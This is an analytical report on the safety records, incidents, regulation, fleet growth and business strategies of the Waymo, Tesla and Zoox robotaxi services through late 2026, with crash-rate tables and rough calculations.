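Waymo's latest analysis covers 271.3 million miles driven through June 2026 with no human driver on board. It includes every crash that meets its criteria, regardless of who was at fault.

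| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The reduction in serious crashes corresponds to three actual crashes against 58 expected. If the figure of 58 is exact, the 95% range for the reduction is 85% to 99%. For injury crashes, with about 183 actual against 1,024 expected, the range is 79% to 85%.

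The count of serious crashes could still rise because Waymo relies on police reports to confirm that an injury was serious, and it marks a case as unknown if the report has not arrived. Two more confirmed cases would lower the reduction in serious crashes only from 95% to 91%.

Waymo's cars avoid some kinds of crash much better than others. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the robotaxi is usually the one that gets hit. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often. Better sensors and software can do less to prevent crashes caused by an inattentive driver behind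 the car.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, applied the method to 56.7 million miles. The largest improvement was again at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes between vehicles was 96% lower than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

The IIHS study is more credible because Waymo did not write it, although it uses Waymo's mileage. It was still a preprint in July 2026. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, it found 64 crashes that a person might have reported to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% range 60% to 75%). The injury crash rate was 81% lower (range 68% to 89%).

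Eric Teoh, the study's lead author, told Claims Journal (2026) it was "fair to say" that Waymo's cars have lower crash rates than human drivers where they operate. Two independent teams that handled unreported crashes differently reached the same conclusion, which seems well supported for the Jaguar on city streets.

### Objections to the human benchmark

The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to account for the 32% of these crashes that people do not report. If it uses the usual method of dividing by 0.68, removing the adjustment lowers the benchmark from 3.77 to about 2.56 and the reduction from 82% to 74%.

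Without that adjustment, Waymo's human benchmarks nearly match those in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues for Phoenix (1.33 against 1.36 injury crashes per million miles) and Los Angeles (1.69 against 1.75). In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is about 4.6 and the study's is 1.28. Much of that difference is probably because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars drive most, while the study averages over a region that includes Oakland and the suburbs.

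Waymo's approach is better in principle, since a taxi in the middle of San Francisco meets more hazards than a commuter in a suburb. But using the regional benchmark instead lowers Waymo's reduction in San Francisco from 90% to 48%. Applying the IIHS rates to Waymo's newest mileage in the four cities both cover gives about 54% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. This test is deliberately harsh, because Waymo has to report injuries that people would never mention to the police.

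About half of the Waymo vehicles in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between automated and human crashes. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82% as well. This is a good answer for the overall result, but it does not show how much safer a passenger is.

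Streetsblog USA (2026), a site that campaigns for safer streets, objects that the average human driver is far too low a standard. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a robotaxi "safe". The comparison is still useful for judging what happens when a robotaxi trip replaces an ordinary car trip. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be a stricter standard, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover.

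Insurance data allow a closer comparison. Waymo cites a study covering 25 million miles that compared its claims with those for cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than the average car. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so having newer cars explains very little of its advantage.

The most important gap is that both Waymo and the IIHS study leave out freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point to Waymo's reliance on pre-mapped city roads. The mileage is still too low to measure deaths separately, so Waymo combines them with serious injuries.

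### What is known about the new vehicles

The next table shows how little of this evidence comes from the three purpose-built vehicles.

| Vehicle | Published mileage | Crash information | Reliable crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo fleet, almost all Jaguars | 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026 | About 183 injury crashes, 3 of them serious | Yes |
| Waymo Ojai | Not separated from the Jaguar | Not separated in Waymo's analysis | No |
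| Tesla Model Y without a monitor | About 380,000 miles by July 2026 | Not separated in published totals | No |
| Tesla Cybercab | None | 8 crashes by mid-November 2026 | No |
| Zoox robotaxi | More than 3 million miles by August 2026 | Federal reports, with no matching driverless mileage | No |

Waymo could fill its own gap in the data fairly soon. If the 300 Ojais in its fleet in late August each drove 150 miles a day, they had covered about 4.5 million miles by early December. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 17 injury crashes, and the Ojais would have three if they crashed at the Jaguar's rate. Injury crashes are common enough to distinguish these two rates, but serious crashes are not. Companies already name the vehicle model in their federal reports, so Waymo would only have to publish the Ojai's mileage separately.

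Electrek estimated in February 2026 that Tesla's Model Y robotaxis in Austin had been in 14 crashes over about 800,000 miles, nearly all of them driven with a safety monitor. The resulting rate is 17.5 crashes per million miles, with a 95% range of 10 to 29. Waymo's rate under similar reporting rules was about 5.6, as the earlier insurance estimate showed. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but Tesla's mileage is extrapolated, and its crashes all happened in one city, while Waymo's figure is an average across four. A monitor should make a service safer, so Tesla's crash rate might have been higher without one.

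The 380,000 unmonitored miles that Tesla had reported by July are too few to show how its safety compares with that of human drivers. Over that distance, human drivers in Austin would have about one injury crash and almost certainly no serious one. Even if Tesla had no serious crashes, the upper limit on its serious-crash rate would be nearly eight per million miles.

The Cybercab had crashed eight times by about two months after the service began, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). No mileage is available for comparison. The cars had no steering wheel, so their miles were not monitored in the usual sense.

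Tesla has not published the mileage needed to compare the Cybercab's eight crashes with Waymo's rate of 5.6 per million miles. The 95% range around a count of eight is roughly 3.5 to 15.8, so the Cybercab's crash rate was clearly higher than Waymo's if the cars had driven fewer than about 600,000 miles by then, and clearly lower if they had driven more than 2.8 million. At 150 miles a day per car since 3 September, those distances correspond to an average of about 50 and 240 cars in service. NHTSA described the initial deployment as "a small number" of vehicles, which makes the higher figure unlikely.

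The count also doesn't show how bad the crashes were, who caused them or whether a camera missed something, so it would be premature to treat the crashes as evidence about driving without lidar. Eight scrapes caused by other drivers in slow traffic would be much less worrying than one Cybercab failing to see a pedestrian.

Zoox was reporting crashes well before it opened its service to the public. Teoh and colleagues found 53 between 2021 and 2024, including ten serious enough that someone might have called the police. None of those ten was recorded as driverless, and Zoox was also testing ordinary cars fitted with its equipment in those years. Dividing these crashes by the 3 million miles driven by its purpose-built vehicle would therefore not give a reliable crash rate, because the two figures cover different fleets.

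Over 3 million miles, human drivers in Waymo's cities would have about 11 injury crashes but fewer than one serious crash. Zoox's mileage is therefore enough for a useful first estimate of injuries, but Zoox would need to publish its driverless miles for each city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that researchers and some members of Congress have long complained about this lack of data. A federal rule requiring companies to report their mileage monthly would probably make it easier to compare the three companies than any new study would.

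### Flooded roads in Atlanta

Crash rates miss some important failures. A robotaxi can block a fire engine without causing a crash, and a single severe crash can end a program whatever its overall crash rate. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

Waymo suspended service in Atlanta in 2026 after its cars drove into floodwater. Claims Journal listed the suspension among its related stories in July. The Ojai was then carrying passengers only in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, so the cars in Atlanta were almost certainly Jaguars.

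Standing water causes problems for every sensor on these vehicles. In camera images, smooth water looks like wet asphalt or reflects the sky. When a lidar pulse hits calm water at a shallow angle, most of it bounces away from the car, leaving a gap in the point cloud where the surface should be. None of the sensors directly measures how deep the water is.

Software can estimate the depth of the water if the car carries a detailed map of the dry road. The map gives the road's height at the water's edge, which is also the height of the water's surface. If the edge is 30 cm above the lowest point of the road, the water at that point is 30 cm deep, enough for a fast current to carry away a small car. The software can also keep the car out of any water whose depth it can't establish, but the car will then stop for many harmless puddles.

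The most likely cause is therefore that the software failed to treat water it was unsure about as a barrier, with a sensor limitation contributing to that failure. More lidar would not have solved the problem. The Cybercab has the same problem with fewer measurements, because it has to infer both the road's shape and the water's edge from video. A taller body helps only a little, since any taxi needs to stay out of deep water to be safe.

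Suspending the service was reasonable, because rain can be forecast several hours ahead and a company that controls its whole fleet can keep every car off the road until the water drains. But heavy summer storms are common in Atlanta and Florida, so suspensions are not a lasting solution.

### Construction zones on California's freeways

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. The DMV found that the cars posed an "imminent hazard", according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones on Bay Area freeways. A widely shared video also showed one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which an officer drives across the lanes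 to slow the traffic behind.

Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere, although the order covers only California. The pause affected the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides in California because of safety problems.

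KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the order will remain in force until Waymo corrects the problems. Both the order and Waymo's wider pause were in effect on 18 November, when Potter described the conditions for resuming.

Sensors are an unlikely explanation. Lidar and cameras are good at detecting traffic cones, which are bright, reflective and upright. Understanding what the cones mean is harder. To close a 12-foot lane on a 65 mph road, American guidelines call for a diagonal row of cones about 780 feet long, with gaps of up to 65 feet. A car can fit through such a gap, so the software has to recognize a dozen objects as a single barrier. A car traveling at 65 mph takes about eight seconds to get from the first cone to the last. Workers may also have put the cones out after Waymo last updated its map.

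A traffic break requires similar understanding. The police car is easy to see and the lane beside it may be empty, but a driver is supposed to know that passing is forbidden. Both failures point to the software rather than the body of the car.

The incidents are not evidence against the Ojai in particular, because Waymo had both Jaguars and Ojais in the Bay Area that autumn and the DMV restricted the company's permits, not a particular model. The Ojai's newer sensors are unlikely to fix the problem, because it arises after detection.

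Because the Ojai has a steering wheel, a Waymo specialist can drive it past work zones to check a correction. The DMV restricted two Waymo permits, one for carrying the public and one for driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), but California has a separate permit for testing with a human driver. Tesla and Zoox would have to do this kind of testing in other cars.

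Waymo's excellent crash statistics do not contradict the DMV because they cover surface streets, where a car that can't handle a situation can usually stop with little danger. Stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous, and only cones separate people in a work zone from traffic. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough freeway miles for a proper comparison with human drivers, so the incidents are the best public evidence on its freeway safety.

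### Zoox's recalls and heavy smoke

On 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. Firefighters had not yet closed the road with cones. 快科技's *一头扎进火灾现场 看见浓烟不会躲！亚马逊Zoox 105辆无人车集体召回打补丁* (2026), which relays a Carscoops report, reports that the vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away from the fire. Remote staff then told it to back out, and firefighters coned off two of the three lanes. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox found no similar cases.

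Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis in July. It was a software recall, so no vehicle had to go to a workshop (Campbell, 2026). Zoox sent an over-the-air update that improves how the system recognizes and responds to smoke, including smoke from burning electric cars. The update had reached the whole fleet by 15 July, 25 days after the incident.

Zoox has the widest range of sensors of the three companies. Its radar and thermal cameras can often see through smoke, so they could well have shown a passable road beyond it. The vehicle lacked software that treats smoke itself as a reason to stay away, as a human driver would. Extra sensors can help detect what is behind smoke, but the software still has to infer that firefighters may be working there.

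A camera-only car might have stopped sooner because its cameras could see nothing. It might also have continued if its software failed to detect the loss of visibility, as NHTSA suspects happened in several crashes of Tesla's consumer cars. Both designs need software written for fires to operate safely near one.

The Zoox vehicle's symmetrical body may have helped it leave, because its sensors give as good a view when backing out as when driving forward. An ordinary car could also have reversed out, but its sensors may give a poorer view behind.

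Zoox also recalled its software several times in 2025. IT之家's *感知系统缺陷导致车辆冲进火场，亚马逊召回105辆Zoox无人出租车* (2026) says those recalls addressed vehicles crossing lanes and wrong predictions of where other cars and pedestrians would go. One followed a collision in Las Vegas in April 2025, when an empty Zoox robotaxi misjudged the path of an approaching car. These were again faults in prediction and planning, and none involved the facing seats, the missing steering wheel or the ability to drive in both directions.

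The number of recalls is a poor measure of safety for all three companies. In the United States, a company has to file a recall when it corrects a safety defect, even if the correction is a download that takes a few minutes. A company that reports small problems promptly will therefore have more recalls than one that disputes them. The nature of the defect and how long it stayed on the road are more informative. Zoox first installed the software with the smoke problem on 23 April, so its vehicles drove with the fault for almost three months before the last one received the update.

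A few days before the recall became public, NHTSA wrote to robotaxi developers about emergency scenes in general. According to 快科技, the agency cited vehicles that had blocked ambulances and fire engines or failed to recognize flashing lights, flares, smoke, flames and cones. Most of these events would not be counted in a company's crash rate.

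## How each company adds cars and cities

A robotaxi company spends months preparing a new city, and most of the work comes before anyone outside the company can book a ride. The usual steps are:

1. Staff drive equipped cars around the area to record its streets. Waymo and Zoox use the recordings to build a detailed map.
2. The cars drive themselves with a trained specialist on board who can take over.
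3. The specialist gets out. The cars drive empty at first, then carry employees.
4. The company gets the permits the state requires, rents depots, installs chargers and trains remote staff. Much of this happens during the testing.
5. Invited members of the public start to ride, often free.
6. The company opens the service to everyone.

Vehicle design matters most in the second step, because only the Ojai has a steering wheel for the specialist. Tesla starts in a new city with Model Ys, and Zoox tests with ordinary cars. On 11 November, Tesla began running Model Ys around the clock in Dallas with nobody in the driver's seat, and it added Cybercabs eight days later, according to 凤凰网's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026).

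Waymo now moves quickly through the last two steps, from admitting its first riders in a city to opening to everyone. It began admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, after tens of thousands had signed up (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). San Diego and Tampa opened to everyone six weeks later, on 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Waymo is expanding much more slowly abroad. It is already investing in facilities in Toronto but aims to carry its first riders there in 2028, CleanTechnica reports.

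Zoox stays longer at each step. It invited its first public riders in San Francisco on 18 November 2025, in an area covering most of SoMa, the Mission and the Design District (Ride AI, 2025). Ten months later, those rides were still free. In Santa Monica, where its vehicles started driving in late November 2026, employees ride first and a public waitlist comes later, according to *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* (Hall, 2026).

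Depots can delay a launch even when the software is ready. Suppose 1,000 vans each drive 150 miles a day and use 330 watt-hours per mile, twice the Cybercab's figure. They need about 50 megawatt-hours a day, and charging them in the eight quietest hours takes a little over 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,000 American homes use on average. The company has to arrange that much power with the local utility well in advance. The same number of Cybercabs would need half as much because the car is small, an advantage that barely shows up in the cost per mile.

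### Detailed maps

A detailed map records lane edges, curbs, signs and traffic lights to within centimeters. The car matches its sensor data to the map to find its position, because satellite positioning can be off by several meters among tall buildings.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as a "prior", a statistical term for the estimate one starts with before new evidence comes in. Bayes' rule shows how a prior and new evidence combine:

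odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(sensor data if true) / P(sensor data if false)

Suppose a map shows a stop sign at a corner, and 99% of mapped signs are still in place. A branch hides most of the sign, and the camera image is ten times as likely if there is no sign as if there is one. The image lowers the odds of a sign from 99:1 to 9.9:1, so the software still calculates a 91% chance that the sign is there. Without a map, if half of all such corners have a sign, the same image would give a 9% chance.

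The rule also shows how an outdated map can mislead the software. If the map puts the odds that a lane is open at 999 to 1 but a crew closed the lane an hour ago, the software must treat the cones as very strong evidence to conclude that the lane is closed. Waymo says its mapping system updates continuously and that the onboard computer concentrates on whatever is new, such as a detour.

Making the first map takes a manageable amount of driving. Denver's service area was about 60 square miles in September. If each square mile has 20 miles of road and cars drive every road ten times, mapping the area would take 12,000 miles of driving. Ten cars that each cover 100 miles a day would finish in 12 days.

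Tesla says its cars do without such maps, meaning that they work out lanes, signs and signals from live video. They still need an ordinary navigation map to choose a route. Doing without detailed maps helps a taxi service in one city modestly, since mapping takes only weeks. It helps far more with the Cybercabs that Tesla wants to sell to private owners, who will expect to use any of the roughly 4 million miles of public road in the United States.

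Tesla does not need to draw a detailed map of a new area, but it evidently still has to check each area before it sends cars there. So far its robotaxis stay within fixed service areas, and Tesla has only now extended the one in Austin to the suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

### Remote assistance

When a Waymo car requests help from remote staff, it often sends a multiple-choice question, such as whether a lane is closed or a stopped truck is parked. In a statement quoted by The Autopian, Waymo says its staff never drive the car remotely and its own software stays in control while receiving guidance.

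This division of work is technically sound. If a person were driving the car remotely at 25 mph, a connection delay of a fifth of a second would let it travel about 2.2 m before the driver began to react. If a slow connection delays the answer to a question, the car just waits longer, though it may block a street while it waits.

Early in 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time for roughly 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. That is close to the ratio of one per 40 assumed in the cost example. No comparable figure seems to be public for Tesla or Zoox.

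*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts 161,824 remote assistance stops by Waymo's cars in California's data for the third quarter of 2026. That is about 4 per 100 rides, or one every 206 miles. At that rate, a car driving 150 miles a day would need help roughly every day and a half.

If the same rate applied to 3,000 cars, 70 workers would each handle only about 1.3 stops an hour. The workers may also respond to requests from cars that keep moving, and a service that must respond within seconds needs spare staff. Still, one worker could probably look after many more than 43 cars.

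Waymo will need that improvement, because the rate per mile did not change between the second and third quarters, so the work grows with the fleet. At today's ratio of staff to cars, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 465 people on duty at all times, and Waymo would have to employ nearly 2,000 to cover every shift.

Senator Ed Markey objects that some of these staff work overseas. He warned that hostile actors could take over a remote office and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles, according to Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*. The Autopian considers this alarmist because the staff cannot steer. That answers most of the objection, but someone giving false answers could still send many cars down closed roads or leave them blocking a street.

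### State permits

Federal rules govern the vehicle, but the states decide who may run a driverless service.

A 2025 Texas law requires a single authorization for commercial driverless operation, and the state's motor vehicle department can restrict or revoke that authorization, according to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Waymo received its authorization on 5 May 2026 and Tesla on 14 May. Each company then adds vehicles to its own list, which allowed Tesla to register 285 Cybercabs in one day.

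California requires approval from two agencies. The DMV decides which vehicles may drive and where, and the CPUC then decides whether they may carry paying passengers. Waymo's filing with the CPUC shows that the DMV approved a much larger operating domain on 21 November 2025. The CPUC gave its approval almost nine months later, in mid-August 2026. Waymo may now serve 18 counties, including San Diego and Sacramento, up from five.

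Tesla's Bay Area cars still have drivers because of California's rules, and Zoox can't yet charge for rides there. When Zoox received its federal exemption, it said it would start paid service in other markets as it met each state's requirements, according to Inland News Today's *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026).

The Nevada Transportation Authority has approved up to 1,000 robotaxis across Clark County under Uber's partnerships with Zoox and Motional, a Hyundai subsidiary. *Zoox robotaxis join the Uber app in Las Vegas* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports the limit but not how the two companies share it.

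### Fleets, rides and cities in late 2026

The table gives the newest figures for each company. Registered vehicles are not necessarily carrying passengers.

| | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 4,000 to 4,500 (October) | 1,507 registered in Texas (17 November); no national total | A little over 100 built (August) |
| Purpose-built vehicles | 447 Ojais registered in Texas (17 November); no national total | 1,107 Cybercabs registered in Texas (26 November) | All |
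| Older models | 874 Jaguars registered in Texas (17 November) | 734 Model Ys registered in Texas (17 November) | None in public service |
| Rides a week | About 500,000 (August); 357,000 of them or more in California (September) | Not published | Paid rides not published; about 3,100 free rides in California (June) |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million (June) | At least 1.2 million (18 October) | More than 3 million (August) |
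| Places served | 15 metropolitan areas (October) | 8 cities, 2 of them with Cybercabs (November) | Las Vegas, paid (November); San Francisco, free (September) |
| Area served | Roughly 1,700 square miles (October, estimate) | Not published | Not published |

Waymo's fleet and city totals come from *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). The area total adds Waymo's later expansion to Bloomberg's estimates for September. Those estimates, reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), come to about 1,490 square miles in 12 metropolitan areas. Waymo then added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

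A larger service area can leave riders farther from the nearest available car. Based on Bloomberg's estimates, Waymo has about 7.5 cars per square mile in Los Angeles and about 1.4 in Phoenix. If the same share of cars is idle in both cities, the nearest idle car is, on average, more than twice as far away in Phoenix.

The Texas register shows how fast the newer vehicles are arriving. Quartz (2026) reported the first counts, and Platform Aeronaut's *Texas registry* (2026) provides the September figures.

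| Date in 2026 | Waymo | Of which Ojais | Tesla | Of which Cybercabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 577 | Not given | 42 | Not given |
| 1 September | 736 | 105 | 314 | 45 |
| 17 November | 1,321 | 447 | 1,507 | 773 |

Waymo's latest national count of Ojais was about 300 in its commercial fleet in August. If those were all in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, the only cities where the public could ride in one at the time, adding the Texas vans gives roughly 750 by mid-November. The number could be well above that, because Waymo has kept adding vans in California. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026*, counted 102 Ojais and 98 Jaguars at one San Francisco depot on 7 October, the first time the vans outnumbered the older cars there.

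The number of registered Cybercabs, by contrast, overstates how many have been in service. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that riders had logged only 518 of the registered cars. Riders will have missed some, so the number that have been in service is between 518 and 1,107.

Tesla's mileage is the least clear figure. Its first safety report gives 608,130 miles without a safety monitor in Dallas from 22 January to 18 October, and more than that in Austin, so the total was at least 1.2 million. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles without saying whether supervised driving counts. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reports that the fleet had covered one million unsupervised miles when the Cybercab launched. Adding nine million in the next three months would take about 670 cars, each driving 150 miles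 a day. Tesla had far fewer cars in September, so the 10 million probably include some supervised miles.

### Waymo: one system for several vehicles

Waymo considers the driving system the hard and expensive part of a robotaxi. Its strategy is to put the system it has built and tested into as many vehicles as it can, so that each improvement reaches all of them. This also protects Waymo when a supplier stops making a vehicle. Jaguar no longer makes the I-PACE, and Waymo could not have grown much further without another vehicle.

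The arrangement leaves Waymo dependent on its suppliers, as the dispute over Chinese vehicles shows. Waymo also has to repeat some of its testing each time it moves the system to a new model, because sensors at different heights have different blind spots and a heavier vehicle brakes differently.

### Tesla: driver assistance first, cheap cars next

Tesla takes the opposite approach. Its customers supervise the software and supply the video used to train the next version. Once the software no longer needs supervision, Tesla can put it into a cheap two-seater and build that car in very large numbers. In this view, the robotaxi company with the most cars on the road will win, and established carmakers can build cars fastest.

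In an August 2026 post, Waymo disputed the central step, calling the idea of improving a driver-assistance system into full autonomy a "false summit", a peak that looks like the top of the mountain until the climber reaches it. The post names no competitor, but Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* interprets it as criticism of Full Self-Driving, which seems right.

Waymo argues that when a person supervises a self-driving system, the driver takes over before the system's mistakes play out, so nobody learns for certain what would have happened. It says removing the driver reveals situations that people had been handling without noticing. Waymo also objects to relying on a single neural network that turns sensor data directly into steering commands. Its cars have a separate system that checks every planned path against traffic law and the limits of physics. Srikanth Thirumalai,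 Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried networks without such checks and that they did not meet its safety standard (Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026)).

Supervised miles are hard to interpret because the software's own safety depends on how many takeovers prevented crashes. Suppose drivers take over once every 1,000 miles. If one takeover in 1,000 prevents a serious crash, the software alone would have one serious crash per million miles, almost five times the human rate in Waymo's cities. If one in 10,000 does, it would have one per 10 million miles, about half the human rate. The takeover logs would look the same in both cases, and even billions of supervised miles wouldn't distinguish them unless engineers could work out what each takeover prevented.

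Tesla's case against this rests on scale and results. It has far more training video than its rivals and can replay takeovers in simulation to estimate what the car would have done. Software trained on every kind of road should also need less preparation for each new city. Tesla's Model Ys have driven without monitors since January, and Cybercabs with no controls now carry paying passengers, using software that grew out of driver assistance.

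Tesla's route has already led to a driverless taxi, so the "false summit" criticism is wrong if it means that the route cannot produce one. The criticism could still be right if it means that the route cannot produce taxis that are safe in large numbers, but Tesla has not published enough about its driverless miles and crashes to tell. Waymo's argument is most convincing on testing, because supervised miles can't replace driverless ones as evidence of safety, whichever company drives them. But Waymo's cars also began with people supervising them, so a supervised start cannot by itself be the mistake.

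Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants others to meet would favor the company with the longest driverless record, and that rapid progress in AI could still open a faster path.

### Zoox: own everything, then share the customers

Zoox wants to own the vehicle, the software and the service. "Because we're vertically integrated, we can do things that other companies can't," Levinson told Axios. Zoox can design the doors, seats, sensors and app to work together, and it keeps the profit that Waymo has to share with suppliers. But it has no other model to fall back on if the vehicle has problems.

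Zoox gave up part of this control on 16 November 2026, when Uber began offering its vehicles in Las Vegas. Customers can't choose a Zoox, but anyone who books an UberX, Comfort, Electric, Comfort Electric or Wait & Save trip may get one. Turning on autonomous rides in the app's settings makes this more likely. Zoox still maintains the vehicles itself. The two companies have also become the ride-hailing and robotaxi partners of MGM Resorts, whose Las Vegas hotels will get marked pickup points.

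Zoox's agreement with Uber makes good sense for a small fleet. Zoox has about 100 vehicles, so customers using its own app face long waits unless a car is nearby. Uber can assign Zoox's cars only the trips that start near them and send human drivers to the rest, which should also reduce Zoox's high share of empty miles. When the companies announced the deal in March, they did not disclose how they would divide the revenue, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Strikes Deal With Amazon’s Zoox to Offer Robotaxi Rides* (2026).

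Waymo's agreement with Uber to match riders with its cars in Austin and Atlanta ends in January 2028, and Waymo plans to offer rides in both cities through its own app. A company with hundreds of cars in a city depends less on a partner to find riders.

Zoox also began serving its first airport in September, with rides between the Las Vegas airport and the Strip (Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026)). Its next market is Los Angeles, where it expects to start commercial service and join the Uber app in 2027.

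### Targets and results

Tesla has missed its targets by the widest margin. In July 2025 Musk said its service would probably reach half the US population by the end of that year, but at year's end it operated in Austin and, with drivers, in the Bay Area. According to Parameter, he had also forecast 1,000 robotaxis within months. Texas listed 42 in late May 2026, and the total passed 1,000 only in the autumn. Tesla's shorter-term promises have become more reliable. In October it said it would bring the Cybercab to Dallas the next month, and it did. Its next target is Miami on 10 December.

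Musk has given a long-term figure of 2 million Cybercabs in the United States. Kothari is skeptical, and a rough calculation supports his doubts. If each car drove 150 miles a day and its trips were as long as Waymo's, 2 million cars would provide about 45 million rides a day, more than all of Uber's trips and deliveries worldwide in late 2025. Fares would have to fall far enough for robotaxis to replace a great deal of private driving.

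Zoox's delays are shorter but regular. It started paid service in August 2026 instead of late 2025, and the Uber rides planned for the summer began in mid-November.

Waymo generally opens cities on time, but its targets for this winter look too ambitious. In 2025 it said it expected to provide a million rides a week by the end of 2026, and in August it was providing half that many. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the company also wants to go from about 4,000 cars in October to 8,000 by the end of December and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Reaching 8,000 on time would take about 80 more cars every working day. Texas, which received a large share of the new Ojai vans, gained about six per working day between September and mid-November.

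### What limits each company now

The California data suggest that vehicle supply is not Waymo's tightest constraint, despite those targets. If the company were short of cars, they would be getting busier. Instead, Waymo drove 18% more miles in the state in the third quarter than in the second, while rides fell by 3% and miles without an assigned rider rose by 50%.

Waymo's rides fell to about 288,000 a week in July and August, then jumped to 357,000 in September, after it returned to the freeways. Hubbard thinks the freeway pause may explain the dip, but also suggests the fleet grew ahead of demand. The state has since closed its freeways to Waymo again, so software validation now seems to limit the company more than vehicle supply does. Vehicle supply will become the limit if Waymo is allowed back on the freeways and seriously tries to reach 20,000 cars.

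In the earlier cost model, the rise in empty miles from 41% to 47.9% of the California total also increases the cost of the $125,000 Ojai from $1.94 to about $2.23 per paid mile.

Tesla has a permit in Texas, and the Cybercabs parked outside its factory suggest it has more vehicles than it can yet use. That leaves software validation and depots as the possible limits on expansion. Validation is the more likely one, because Tesla already runs Model Ys in six other cities but has been adding Cybercabs to one city at a time. In California, Tesla first needs permits.

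In Nevada, vehicle supply limits Zoox's growth. The company has permission to charge for rides there, and its roughly 100 vehicles are far below both the county-wide limit of 1,000 and the federal limit of 2,500 a year. Its plant built one vehicle per working day in 2025, and at that rate Zoox would need more than three and a half years to build another 900. In California, Zoox already carries passengers but needs state permits before it can charge them.
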